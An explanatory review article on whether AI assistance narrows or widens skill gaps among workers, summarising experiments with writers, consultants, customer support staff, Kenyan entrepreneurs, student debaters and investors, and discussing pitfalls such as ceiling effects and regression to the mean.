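# Does AI Assistance Narrow or Widen Gaps in Human Skill?

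## What does it mean for AI to narrow a skill gap?

Researchers who study AI at work and in education disagree about how it affects differences in skill. Some think AI assistance raises weak performers towards the middle, so that a clumsy writer or a newly hired support agent produces work close to that of a good one. Others think it mainly makes differences in skill harder to see, because people's work becomes more alike while their skills remain about as unequal as before.

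The AI in most of these studies is a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict the next word, which enables it to write text. With an assistant such as ChatGPT, a person types a request into a chat window and the model returns a draft, an answer or a piece of code, which the person can use, change or ignore.

In 2023, the management scholar Ethan Mollick argued in the newsletter One Useful Thing that AI could be a "skills leveler". Mollick had just helped run an experiment on management consultants, and its results, together with those from studies of writers, law students and support agents, looked like strong evidence for this view. Mollick also allowed for two other outcomes: an "escalator", where everyone improves but keeps the same rank, and a "kingmaker", where a few people with a gift for working with AI gain enormously. *Automation Experiments and Inequality*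 (Benzell and Myers, 2025) lists ten studies that compared stronger and weaker workers. The gap between them shrank in seven studies and grew in three.

The second view draws heavily on the economics of hiring. An employer can't observe an applicant's ability directly and has to infer it from a signal, such as a cover letter. The signal is informative because capable applicants can produce a good one with less effort than others. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* tries to measure how much evaluators lose when AI makes good signals easy for everyone to produce. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) uses a mathematical model to examine an extreme case, in which AI is so capable that the effort needed to perform well no longer depends on ability, and people who screen by performance can no longer tell who is able. With weaker AI, in the same model, able people still stand out through creative work.

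The debate over AI and skill gaps follows an older one about technology and pay. For about four decades, computers mostly favoured educated workers, a pattern economists call skill-biased technical change. In *Applying AI to Rebuild Middle Class Jobs* (2024), the labour economist David Autor explains that computers took over clerical and production work that followed explicit rules, which had supported a middle class without degrees. They also made information easier to get for doctors, lawyers and managers, whose judgement then became more valuable. Autor argues that AI could reverse this pattern because it learns from examples and can therefore support judgement itself, letting more people do work now reserved for elite experts. His example is the nurse practitioner, a registered nurse with a further master's degree who diagnoses and prescribes, as only physicians once did. Autor calls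 the thesis "not a forecast", and it applies only to people who already have some training. AI will not generally let an untrained adult insert a catheter safely. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) contrast Autor's hope with the economist Daron Acemoglu's warning that the effects on labour markets may be smaller and less equally spread.

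### Performance, ability and what the work reveals

People disagree partly because they use the same words to make different claims. In an invented example, two workers do a task graded out of 100, first alone and then with an AI assistant. They then work alone again on a new task of the same difficulty.

| | Weaker worker | Stronger worker | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 40 | 80 | 40 |
| With AI | 75 | 85 | 10 |
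| After the AI is removed | 45 | 80 | 35 |

People who claim that AI evens out performance are comparing the first two rows. The performance gap, the difference in output between stronger and weaker people, falls from 40 points to 10. Here, "narrowing" means a fall in this gap and "widening" means a rise. The claim is about assisted performance, the quality or quantity of what a person produces with AI, and it is true of these two workers.

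The first and last rows show whether AI has raised anyone's unassisted ability, which is how well a person does the task without AI. The weaker worker gained 35 points with the assistant but kept only 5 of them without it, and the stronger worker kept none. The gap in ability therefore narrowed from 40 points to 35. Looking only at the assisted scores would overstate that change sixfold.

The claim that AI hides ability concerns a third party, such as a manager who sees only the middle row. To that manager the two workers look nearly equal, although they are still 35 points apart without the assistant. Masking means that assisted work reveals less about a worker's unassisted ability than unassisted work did. It is different from narrowing, but the two often go together because scores vary by chance. If scores were exact, a ten-point gap would identify the stronger worker as reliably as a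 forty-point one. Suppose instead that each worker's scores are normally distributed from one piece of work to the next, with a standard deviation (SD, the usual measure of spread) of 10 points. The weaker worker then beats the stronger in about one in 400 comparisons when they work alone and about one in four when they use AI.

That matters because most employers judge by the product. *The Fabricated Front* (2026), an interview study of people who use AI at work, describes the assumption that if a document is adequate, somebody must have done the work behind it adequately.

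Experiments give good reason to distinguish performance from ability. In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang gave professionals ChatGPT for a writing task in early 2023. A third of the ChatGPT group reported submitting its first output unedited, and those who used it earned no higher grades, on average, than raw ChatGPT text that the researchers mixed in with the essays. Letting the AI do the task in this way is delegation. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) infers from such behaviour that gains in output may come more from delegation than from any gain in skill.

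### How a study tests for narrowing

In the basic design, researchers first measure each person's baseline skill, which is how well they perform before anyone gets AI. They then randomly assign some people to get the assistant, give everyone another task, and compare the gains of people who started low with the gains of people who started high. Random assignment evens out differences in skill or enthusiasm that might exist between people who choose to use AI and people who don't.

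Noy and Zhang's experiment is a clear example. They recruited 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers, and gave each two writing tasks from their own occupation that took 20 to 30 minutes. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT and the other half for an unrelated text editor, so that both groups had the same inconvenience. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

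An average effect doesn't show whether AI narrows a skill gap, because the same average can result from different distributions of gains. Dang and Nguyen (2026), in *Verified, not generated*, studied a university economics course in which a tutor checked AI-made study materials before students saw them. Access was associated with an average advantage of 2.34 marks out of 50, and about three-quarters of that came from the lowest-scoring fifth. The study compared two year groups and two halves of the course, and did not randomise access. If the same average advantage had come from the top fifth instead, the gap would have grown.

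Researchers therefore estimate the difference between the groups' gains directly. Cruces and colleagues asked 1,174 adults in Argentina to answer an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, and gave a random half of them an assistant built on GPT-4.1. They sorted people by education and fitted this equation to the scores:

score = β₀ + β₁ × (more educated) + β₂ × (has AI) + β₃ × (more educated and has AI)

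Each bracket is 1 if the description fits the person and 0 if it does not. β₁ is the gap without AI, which Cruces and colleagues found to be 0.548 SD. β₂ is the less educated group's gain from AI access, 1.242 SD. β₃ is the more educated group's gain minus the less educated group's, and its negative value, −0.408 SD, means the gap narrowed. Adding β₃ to the original gap leaves 0.14 SD, so AI closed about three-quarters of the gap. These are effects of having access to the assistant. Some people with access ignored it, and the researchers suspected that 13% of the comparison group consulted an AI, so the effect of using one is probably somewhat larger.

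The participants then answered questions about the same problem with no assistant, which corresponds roughly to the last row of the invented table. The education gap was 0.200 SD among those who had just had access to AI and 0.300 SD among those who never had it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The 0.200 can't be compared with the earlier 0.548, because these questions were different and gave a different spread of scores.

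### Percentages, ceilings and noisy baselines

Percentage gains can mislead a careless reader even when a study follows this design. Mollick reported that consultants in the lower half of a first test improved the quality of their work by 43% with AI, against 17% for the upper half. If a weaker worker starts at 50 points and a stronger one at 100, these gains take them to 71.5 and 117. The absolute gap narrows only slightly, from 50 points to 45.5. The relative gap narrows more, since the stronger worker used to score twice as high as the weaker one and now scores about 1.6 times as high. If the stronger worker still gained 17%, any gain between 17% and 34% for the weaker one would even widen the absolute gap while narrowing the relative one.

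How much a gap closes depends on how far apart people start. The two halves of the consultants started only 22% apart, so the same percentages nearly closed their gap, to 4% by Mollick's account. Benzell and Myers use the plain difference in output in their analysis, and note that many common measures of inequality divide by some overall level, which makes settings easier to compare. Either choice is defensible, but a claim of narrowing should come with the starting scores.

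A capped scale can also make a skill gap appear to narrow. On a test with a maximum score of 100, a worker who starts at 80 can gain at most 20 points, however good the assistant is, while one who starts at 40 can gain 60. This ceiling effect may be present in Noy and Zhang's results, which used a seven-point scale. People with high first grades kept them when they got ChatGPT, but it is hard to say whether the tool did nothing for their writing or the scale had no room to record an improvement. The grading scale doesn't limit time savings, and ChatGPT saved strong and weak writers about the same ten minutes, so there was little sign of narrowing in speed.

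Cruces and colleagues checked for a ceiling effect. Among people with AI, only about 13% of the less educated and 21% of the more educated scored in the top band, from 9.75 to 10. The ceiling may have reduced the more educated group's gain slightly more, but most people scored below it, so it can hardly explain why the gap fell by three-quarters.

The least obvious trap is regression to the mean. A score on one short task reflects both skill and luck, such as a topic that suits the writer or a generous grader. When two of Noy and Zhang's graders read the same essay, their grades correlated at only 0.44, where 1 would be perfect agreement. If researchers group people by such a score, unlucky people are overrepresented in the bottom group and lucky people in the top group. On the next task, luck is spread more evenly, so the bottom group's average rises, the top group's falls, and the gap shrinks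 even without AI.

Noy and Zhang's data show how large this drift can be. Among people without ChatGPT, someone who scored one point above a colleague on the first task scored, on average, only 0.41 points above them on the second. For two people with first grades of 2 and 6, the expected gap on the second task is about 1.7 points without ChatGPT and about 0.6 with it. A researcher with no control group would see the gap fall from 4 to 0.6 and credit the AI with all of it, though most of that fall would have happened anyway. ChatGPT reduced the gap from 1.7 to 0.6, a cut of about two-thirds. Cruces and colleagues largely avoided this problem by sorting people by education, which doesn't depend on luck in a single task.

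The consultants' gains of 43% and 17% are open to this objection. A reader of One Useful Thing said the jump at the bottom looked like regression to the mean and suggested checking whether the bottom half of the control group had also improved. The published article, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026), plots earlier and later scores for the top and bottom halves of the AI users only. The experiment had a randomised control group, so the average gain stands. The extra gain at the bottom is less certain, because some unknown part of it may be regression to the mean.

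## Do weaker workers gain more when everyone does the same task?

When everyone does the same task, weaker workers usually gain more from an AI assistant than stronger ones. The main evidence outside software comes from four studies, two of professionals doing one-off assignments and two of customer support staff doing their ordinary jobs. All four found that the gap narrowed, although luck in the baseline scores probably inflates some of the estimates.

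### Writing and consulting assignments

Noy and Zhang ran their writing experiment in early 2023 with GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. The professionals wrote press releases, short reports, analysis plans and delicate emails. Four in five of those offered ChatGPT used it. Access cut the average writing time by about 40% and raised the average grade by 18%, or 0.45 SD. People with a low grade on the first task gained one to two points on the seven-point scale, while those with a high grade finished faster but did not improve their grades.

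This is the most secure case of narrowing among the four because it has a control group, though there may have been a ceiling on grades. Weak incentives don't seem to explain why the top participants didn't gain, since the results barely changed when some participants could earn an extra $3 for a grade of 6 or 7.

Most participants made few or no changes to the text ChatGPT gave them, so most of what the graders read was ChatGPT's writing. A third reported submitting the text unedited, and another 53% reported editing it first. These editors were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and most of the changes were superficial, such as filling in a placeholder or moving a sentence. People who worked on the text for longer got no better grades. Noy and Zhang's March 2023 working paper, which had 444 participants instead of the final 453, reported an unedited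 share of 68%.

The consultants in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* did harder work and were a more selective group. All 758 worked for Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which hires about 1% of applicants. After a baseline task, the experimenters randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. One set of 18 tasks, from creative to analytical, was within GPT-4's abilities. AI users completed 12.2% more of these tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work. BCG collected the data and employed three of the authors.

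In the best-known figures for narrowing among the consultants, quality rose 43% for the lower half and 17% for the upper half. *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Business Data Solutions' summary of the article, gives 31% and 11% instead. If the halves start 22% apart, the first pair of gains leaves them about level and the second leaves them about 3% apart, so most of the gap closes either way. Regression to the mean is a bigger reason to doubt the narrowing, because the published comparison of the halves covers only AI users.

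The consultants also did a complex managerial task that the researchers chose because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Without AI, 84.5% got it right. In the two groups with AI, 60.0% and 70.6% did, which is about 19 percentage points lower on average. According to Business Data Solutions, AI also made the answers more coherent, even when they were wrong.

The researchers call the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly a "jagged technological frontier", because two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may lie on opposite sides of it. At the time, language models were good at generating ideas and some were bad at basic arithmetic, roughly the reverse of what people expect from a computer. The consultants relied on GPT-4 too much even though they were experienced in this kind of work.

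Findings about weaker workers on tasks inside the frontier, which AI does well, may not apply outside it. Accepting the AI's answer raises a worker's performance towards the AI's level on tasks inside the frontier but lowers their score on tasks outside it. The average fall of 19 points on one such task doesn't show whether weaker or stronger consultants were misled more often, so the gap between them could have grown or shrunk.

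### Customer support

A one-off assignment can't show whether people keep using a tool, or use it well, over months of real work. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) followed 5,172 customer support workers at a Fortune 500 company that sells business software. Most worked outside the United States, mainly in the Philippines, and answered technical questions from American small-business owners in chats of about 40 minutes. The company assigned each chat to whoever was free, so stronger and weaker workers faced similar problems. An AI assistant built on GPT-3 read each chat and suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the worker could use, edit or ignore. The company introduced it mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

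The company randomised access only in a pilot with about 50 workers. In the main rollout, workers got the tool at different times because two trainers had to teach every new user and managers chose the order. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each worker's output after getting the tool with the change over the same months among workers who didn't have it. On average, workers with the tool resolved 0.30 more problems per hour, a 15% rise from 1.97. The pilot gave a similar result. The estimate could be too high if managers favoured people who were about to improve anyway, but it grew when the researchers used the date each worker's team first got access instead of the worker's own.

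To measure skill, the researchers ranked workers on speed, share of problems solved and customer satisfaction, and averaged the ranks over three months. The bottom fifth gained about 0.5 resolutions per hour, or 36%, while the top fifth showed no significant gain. The gap therefore narrowed in both absolute and relative terms. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain this because resolutions per hour have no maximum.

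Luck is harder to rule out, though averaging performance over three months reduces its effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that raw output rose in the top, middle and bottom thirds of workers after the tool arrived, whereas regression to the mean alone would have lowered the top third's output. Luck is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, but it could still have increased the gains at the bottom and reduced those at the top.

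The results by experience are more reliable, because a lucky month doesn't change how long someone has been in the job. Workers in their first month gained 0.7 resolutions per hour, while those with more than a year of experience gained nothing. New workers who had the assistant from the start reached 2.5 resolutions per hour after two months, while those who never had it took eight to ten.

Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a much larger randomised test. For four weeks in early 2024, the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba gave 2,895 of 5,940 recently hired support workers an assistant built on its Qwen language models. The workers handled refunds, exchanges and repairs on Alibaba's shopping platform Taobao, often in several chats at once. The assistant suggested what the customer's problem was and how to solve it, and the worker could send the suggestion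 with one click.

Access to the assistant shortened the time needed to identify the problem by 7.9% and raised the average customer rating by 0.042 on a five-point scale. It had no measurable effect on how often customers came back with the same problem within three days, which happened after 38% of chats. Ni and colleagues point out that company rules, which the assistant didn't change, determined which solutions workers could offer.

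Workers differed widely around these small averages. Ni and colleagues sorted workers into fifths by their average customer rating in the four weeks before the test. The table shows how often the workers with access used the assistant, how their ratings changed, and the estimated effect of access.

| Fifth, by earlier rating | Chats in which they used AI | Rating before | Rating with access | Change | Estimated effect |
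|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 39.3% | 2.18 | 2.98 | +0.80 | +0.81 |
| Second | 25.3% | 2.88 | 3.14 | +0.26 | +0.19 |
| Middle | 21.9% | 3.27 | 3.41 | +0.14 | +0.08 |
| Fourth | 18.0% | 3.64 | 3.67 | +0.03 | −0.02 |
| Highest | 18.3% | 4.01 | 3.85 | −0.16 | −0.28 |

The gap between the highest and lowest fifths of workers fell by more than half, from 1.82 points to 0.87. The lowest fifth used the assistant about twice as often as the highest. Their chats took 5.7% less time than before, while the highest fifth's chats took about as long.

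Random assignment protects the average effect from bias, but the estimates for each fifth of workers are less reliable. The regression, as reported, adjusts for the worker, the day and recent workload, but has no separate term for how each fifth of the control group changed. Recovery from a bad month would therefore count as an effect of AI, and the estimated effects do follow the raw changes closely. Workers had received an average of about 37 ratings each before the test, and individual ratings vary so much that luck alone would typically move an average of 37 by about 0.3 points. On a rough calculation, this would shrink the gap between the top and bottom fifths by about 20% without any AI, and by more if many workers had only a few ratings. Some real narrowing probably remains, but 0.81 is likely too high for the bottom fifth and −0.28 too low for the top.

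Stronger and weaker workers may also have had different customers, because Taobao's system takes past performance into account when it matches customers to workers. However, the mix of refunds, exchanges and other issues was similar across the fifths.

### Losses at the top

Both support studies found that the best workers did slightly worse in some respects. At the software company, the most skilled workers solved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. Some of these workers may have ranked highly partly through luck, so their scores could have fallen anyway, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the same small losses among the most experienced workers, whom they had not selected for high scores. At Alibaba, customers of the top fifth of workers became 0.9 percentage points more likely to return with the same problem. Ni and colleagues hadn't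 sorted workers by this measure, so luck is less likely to explain this rise than the fall in ratings.

Ni and colleagues suspect that the assistant disrupted routines that had worked well. They estimate that a top-fifth worker who went from never using it to using it in every chat would spend about 27% more time away in other chats (an imprecise figure) and take 9% longer to reply. More customers would come back within ten minutes. They found little support for other explanations. The suggestions matched the customer's problem about as often for the top fifth as for the bottom fifth, and top workers with access handled no more chats than those without it. In a later survey, the highest-ranked workers liked the tool less than the lowest-ranked did, and about half of those who left comments complained about its accuracy.

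Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest instead that recommendations may distract experts, or lead them to accept an adequate reply when they would otherwise have written a better one. Whatever the cause, part of the narrowing in customer support comes from strong workers getting worse, so the smaller gap is not entirely an improvement.

### Good practice or the model's own work?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute weaker workers' gains to how the assistant was trained. Its developer used past support chats labelled with their outcomes, such as whether the worker solved the problem and how long it took, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Good support workers have habits that are hard to put in a manual. For example, they tend to ask more questions before offering a solution, which keeps them from solving the wrong problem. A model can learn such habits from examples and suggest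 them to a new worker during a chat. The best workers gain little because the assistant mostly suggests what they already do.

Several findings fit this account. After the tool arrived, weaker workers' messages became more like those of stronger ones. The two groups followed its suggestions at similar rates, so the weaker workers' larger gains didn't come from using it more. Chats about moderately rare problems became 14% shorter, compared with about 10% for the most common problems and 11% for the rarest. We would expect this pattern if the assistant draws on many workers' experience, since a single worker seldom sees a moderately rare problem but the company's archive contains many examples. The differences are small, though, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their evidence on the spread of good practice suggestive.

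Less experienced workers may also gain more from simpler AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study of taxi drivers whose software suggested routes with many potential customers. The software cut their search time by 5%, and the least experienced drivers benefited most.

A second explanation, which requires no transfer of expertise, is that people hand in the model's work, so their results are similar however much their own skills differ. Noy and Zhang's data fit this well. Among people without ChatGPT, scoring one point higher on the first task predicted scoring 0.41 points higher on the second. The decision to use ChatGPT was unrelated to people's first grades. So if the 80% who used it all handed in work of the same average quality, and the other 20% wrote as well as they would have without access, the expected difference would fall to a fifth of 0.41, or about 0.08. Noy and Zhang measured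 0.14, which differs from 0.08 by well under the margin of error. This suggests that the users' own skill mattered little.

Noy and Zhang also tested whether ChatGPT mainly helped people with good ideas put them into words. If it did, those whose writing was weak relative to their other skills should have gained the most. In the working paper, they found no clear sign of this, using either people's own rankings of their skills or the graders' separate marks for writing. This too suggests that ChatGPT did the whole task for people, including supplying the ideas.

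Handing in the model's work explains the results of the support studies less fully. Workers at the software company followed 38% of the suggestions on average, and in 30% to 40% of chats they got no suggestion at all. At Alibaba, workers sent an unedited suggestion in only about 17% of chats, so they still wrote most of the messages themselves. At the software company, the workers who followed the most suggestions gained close to 25% in productivity, against 10% for those who followed the fewest. Some of that difference may be because people who found the tool useful used it more.

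Even when good practice spreads, the workers who adopt it may not have learned it. New workers' messages would grow more similar to experts' whether the workers were learning or just copying experts' sentences. Either would narrow gaps in assisted performance, but only learning would raise unassisted ability. Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked for learning during software outages and found some signs of it.

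If assistants work by spreading good practice, they need a continuing supply of it. The top workers in the software company followed more of the suggestions over time, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their chats. If they stop writing their own replies, later versions of the model will have fewer expert examples to learn from, especially for new problems. During their study, however, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that workers who received later versions gained as much in their first month as those who had received earlier ones.

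### From a set task to a job

These four studies used GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and an early-2024 version of Qwen, all much weaker than the best models of late 2026. Newer studies have mostly found narrowing too. Cruces and colleagues found it between education groups with GPT-4.1, and Ni and colleagues cite another recent experiment with customer chats, by Zhang and Narayandas, in which less experienced workers gained more. *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review of research up to March 2026 in the newsletter aleximas, concludes that equalising effects are more common, with notable exceptions. In one of the studies it covers, AI improved the product ideas of 776 employees at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble and made those of technical and commercial specialists more balanced. This narrows a difference in the kind of expertise people have, but not necessarily in their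 level of skill.

As models improve, the weakest workers may not continue to gain a lot while the strongest gain nothing. The best writers in Noy and Zhang's study probably gained nothing in quality because GPT-3.5 wrote no better than they did, or because their scores were already at the top of the scale. A model that writes better than every participant would improve everyone's work. If they all handed in its text, the gap on that task would still shrink, because the weaker writers would improve more.

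The studies show that an assistant suited to a task can supply much of what weaker workers lack on that task. A job also requires people to work out what the task is. Noy and Zhang chose assignments that could be described in a short prompt and didn't require inside knowledge of a company or precise facts. Two weeks later, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful there, mostly because it lacked knowledge specific to their job. Noy and Zhang expect AI to depend more on human skill in real work than in their experiment. The consultants' results also suggest this, because a project can contain tasks on both sides of the frontier and somebody has to tell them apart.

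A set task also limits how stronger workers can use their advantage. A good writer who saved ten minutes in the experiment couldn't use them for a harder assignment or an extra client. The measured gap leaves out these uses of saved time, which could matter a lot in jobs where people choose their own work.

The range of skill was also limited. The consultants in the "lower half" had passed one of the most selective hiring processes in business. Alibaba's "highest fifth" were the best of a group that averaged about four months' experience. A smaller gap within such groups can't show whether AI would bring a typical office worker closer to a BCG consultant, or a beginner in customer support closer to someone with ten years in the job.

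Finally, the researchers and employers in these studies decided who got the AI. Alibaba's weaker workers used it more than stronger ones did when it appeared in their chat window, and the weaker writers in Noy and Zhang's experiment were as willing to use ChatGPT as the stronger ones. People who have to find and learn a tool on their own may behave differently. aleximas cites a BCG survey in which managers used AI at nearly twice the rate of front-line workers. If people who are already ahead take up AI first, gaps in output within a workforce could grow, even though AI helps weaker workers more when both groups use it.

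## When do stronger performers gain more?

Three of the ten studies on Benzell and Myers's list found that AI helped stronger performers more. The participants were small-business owners in Kenya, student debaters in Spain and people forecasting company earnings. Based on these experiments, AI seems to favour stronger people when they must interpret its output or act on it themselves. The evidence is limited, because there are few experiments, some of them small, and they used models from 2023 and 2024. They don't support a claim as broad as the one Benzell and Myers quote from *The Economist*, which concluded from newer research in June 2025 that high performers benefit far more than their peers on complex tasks.

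### Business advice in Kenya

In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small-business owners across Kenya. They were 26 on average, about half had finished college, and two-thirds worked in food, clothing or agriculture. A random half got a WhatsApp adviser built on GPT-4. The others got a standard business guide, according to aleximas. Owners could ask the adviser anything. A coffee vendor asked how to politely refuse credit to customers who didn't pay, and a hotel owner asked what to do about items that kept disappearing.

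Owners reported their weekly and monthly revenue and profit in three surveys before the adviser became available and four afterwards, between May and November 2023. Otis and colleagues combined these figures into one index and split the owners at the median of their earlier performance. They compared owners who had the adviser with owners in the same half who didn't. Regression to the mean, which makes several of the estimates of narrowing harder to interpret, would affect both groups alike, so it can't explain these results.

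*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* found that an AI adviser had no detectable effect on entrepreneurs' performance on average. In the published version, the lower-performing half did nearly 10% worse because of the adviser, while the upper half may have done over 15% better. The gap between them grew by more than 0.20 standard deviations. An earlier version reported a loss of about 8% for the lower half.

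The evidence that weaker performers lost is stronger than the evidence that stronger performers gained. If the adviser had made no difference, chance would produce an effect as large as the loss in fewer than one in 200 such experiments, and an effect as large as the gain in about one in 14. The raw profit figures also fit a widening gap. Before the adviser was introduced, profits were about equally spread out in the two groups. Afterward, average monthly profit was about 26,000 Kenyan shillings in both, but the standard deviation was 34,083 shillings among owners with the adviser and 27,924 among those without.

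To find the cause, Otis and colleagues examined the questions owners asked, the advice they received and the advice they acted on. They sorted the questions into ten topics, such as marketing and managing stock, and no topic's share differed between stronger and weaker owners by more than about 2.5 percentage points. The advice the two groups received was also similar, and what an owner typed was the only information the adviser had for distinguishing a struggling business from a thriving one.

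The remaining explanation is which advice the owners chose to follow. The adviser's suggestions varied in quality. Otis and colleagues contrast generic advice to cut prices, which can lower a shop's income, with specific advice to rent out new gaming accessories, which can raise it. An owner who can tell which suggestion suits the business will profit from a list that loses money for an owner who can't.

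This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it comes partly from ruling out others. Otis and colleagues surveyed the owners about seven other possible causes, including management practices, innovation and use of technology, and found no clear effect on any of them after adjusting for the number of tests. The results also weren't clearly different for owners who already used ChatGPT every week, which counts against the idea that the stronger owners were just more familiar with the tool.

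Judgement is harder to separate from resources. An owner's earlier income depends on location, savings and local demand as well as skill. Anybody can cut prices, but new gaming accessories cost money, so some weaker owners may have recognised the better suggestion and been unable to afford it. The experiment shows that a gap between businesses grew, but only part of that gap reflects differences in ability.

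### Debating with ChatGPT

In *When GenAI Increases Inequality*, Roldán-Monés (2026) tested AI on a task that requires speaking and responding to an opponent. *Management Science* published the study in November 2026, but the experiment took place in March and April 2023, when ChatGPT ran on GPT-3.5. According to the 2024 working paper, 142 undergraduates at two Spanish universities debated economic policy one-on-one, on questions such as whether the state should set rents.

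Every student did a first debate without AI, which gave a baseline score. A random half then had 20 minutes of training in ChatGPT and could use it to prepare for up to three more debates. The other half could use the internet but not AI. Each student had three minutes for an opening statement and two for a reply. Three judges who didn't know about the experiment, all former debating champions or debating teachers, marked a recording of each debate out of 50.

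Students with ChatGPT scored 2.2% higher on average, a difference that chance could easily explain. Roldán-Monés then split them by whether they held a scholarship for academic excellence. These are the average scores, adjusted for the students' first-round results and backgrounds:

| | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No merit scholarship | 30.5 | 31.0 | 1.5% |
| Merit scholarship | 30.2 | 33.8 | 11.8% |

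Without ChatGPT, the scholarship holders debated no better than anyone else, so by this measure ChatGPT created a gap rather than widening an existing one. The scholarship is a sign of academic ability, which may have had little to do with winning a debate until ChatGPT supplied many economic arguments to sort through.

A second measure, the score in the first debate, fits the usual meaning of widening better. Students in the top half gained 2.36 points from ChatGPT, and those in the bottom half gained nothing. The working paper gives the top half's gain as 0.47 standard deviations in one place and 0.8 in another. Scores had a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, so the gain was about 0.5 standard deviations.

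The scholarship result is based on only about 21 scholarship holders, roughly nine with ChatGPT and twelve without. Their extra gain was 3.8 points in the simpler analysis and 3.1 points with a full set of background variables. The second estimate has a standard error of 1.7, so a true difference of zero is hard to rule out.

Roldán-Monés also examined the five qualities that the judges marked out of ten. Scholarship holders gained between 1.4 and 1.9 points on each of credible evidence, rhetoric, refuting the opponent and having the better arguments. The other students gained only in clarity, by about a quarter of a point. The scholarship holders' gains look too large, because their five effects add up to 6.6 points but their total score rose by only 3.6. We would expect this kind of inconsistency from an analysis that adjusts for about ten background variables among 21 people.

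Roldán-Monés argues that AI narrows gaps in performance when people can copy its output, as with a press release, and favours more able people when they have to respond to something unpredictable. The debate fits this explanation only partly. Students were allowed to read a prepared speech from a screen, so a weak debater could have read out ChatGPT's text for three of the five minutes. Only the reply had to be improvised, but scholarship holders seem to have gained about as much in the credibility of their evidence as in refutation.

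Knowing which material to trust may have mattered as much as thinking quickly. ChatGPT raised scores by 1.7 points for students who had to defend the position with strong support in economic research, but made no difference for those who had to defend the opposing position. GPT-3.5 also tended to invent references, and students who knew some economics were more likely to notice.

### Forecasting company earnings

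In *AI, Investment Decisions, and Inequality* (2024), Alex Kim, David Kim, Muhn, Nikolaev and So studied a task with a definite right answer, predicting whether a company's earnings would rise the following year. Participants worked from the transcript of an earnings call, in which executives discuss their results with investors and analysts. The transcripts came from 200 companies listed in the United States between 2010 and 2022, with company names removed.

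In a study described in LeCompte's *Usefulness of AI Chatbots to Individual Investors*, Kim and colleagues asked GPT-4o to write two summaries of each call, one for people with little financial knowledge and one for people with college-level knowledge and experience of buying shares. They classed participants as sophisticated or unsophisticated investors by their answers to opening questions, and randomly gave each participant the full transcript or one of the two kinds of summary. Participants rated the chance that earnings would rise, from −5 to 5, and divided an imaginary $1,000 among two similar companies and cash.

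Reading a summary written for their level, instead of the full transcript, made sophisticated participants' forecasts 18% more accurate and unsophisticated participants' forecasts 7% more accurate. The trial's registration, *AI, Investor Expertise, and Investment Decisions* (Muhn, 2024), defines accuracy by the distance between a forecast and what happened. For example, a rating of 3 counts as an 80% chance that earnings will rise, so the error is 0.2 if they rise and 0.8 if they don't.

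If the percentages are reductions in this error, the absolute gap almost certainly widened as well. For the unsophisticated group's 7% reduction to equal the sophisticated group's 18% reduction in absolute terms, its starting error would have to be more than 2.5 times as large. That is unlikely, because someone who always answers 0 has an error of only 0.5. Even if the unsophisticated group started out no better than that, the sophisticated group would need a starting error below 0.2 on a question that professionals find hard.

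However, the two groups read different texts. The summary for sophisticated readers may have kept more of the information that predicts earnings, which would explain part of their larger gain. The support workers at Alibaba all had the same assistant. Kim and colleagues' result is more relevant when AI adapts its answers to each user, as chatbots can. A simple summary is easier for a beginner to follow, but the beginner still has to work out what it implies for next year's earnings, and financial knowledge helps with that.

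Kim and colleagues ran a second experiment in which some participants could question a chatbot about the calls. Muhn registered plans for 400 participants in this experiment and 1,800 in the test of summaries. At the planned sizes, the test of summaries would be the largest of the three experiments in which gaps widened.

Evidence from real markets seems to conflict with these results. *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (Koziatek, 2025) describes a study, co-written by accounting professor Xiumin Martin, which found that amateur investors' trading around earnings calls became more like that of large institutions after ChatGPT's release. But similar trades don't guarantee similar profits, and other things changed in the same period. Both findings could also be true. If better-informed amateurs use AI to catch up with professionals, the gap between amateurs and professionals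 narrows while the gap among amateurs widens.

### Researchers and their output

Tianyu Jiang and Yuqing Wang found similarly mixed results among economists in *Equalizing or Polarizing? Generative AI and Research Productivity in Economics* (2026). They combined publication records from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a large American network of economists, with estimates of how much AI-assisted writing papers contained and a survey of 227 academics. According to EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap, Wider Seniority Gap* (October 2026), where economists were more exposed to AI, the output gap between those with and without research assistants was smaller, but the gap between senior and junior economists was larger.

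Junior economists used AI more and were more likely to use agents, which carry out many steps themselves. Jiang and Wang therefore think senior economists got more out of each use. In their model, AI makes research easier to carry out, which helps people without research assistants. Deciding what is worth researching then becomes the scarce skill, and experience helps with that.

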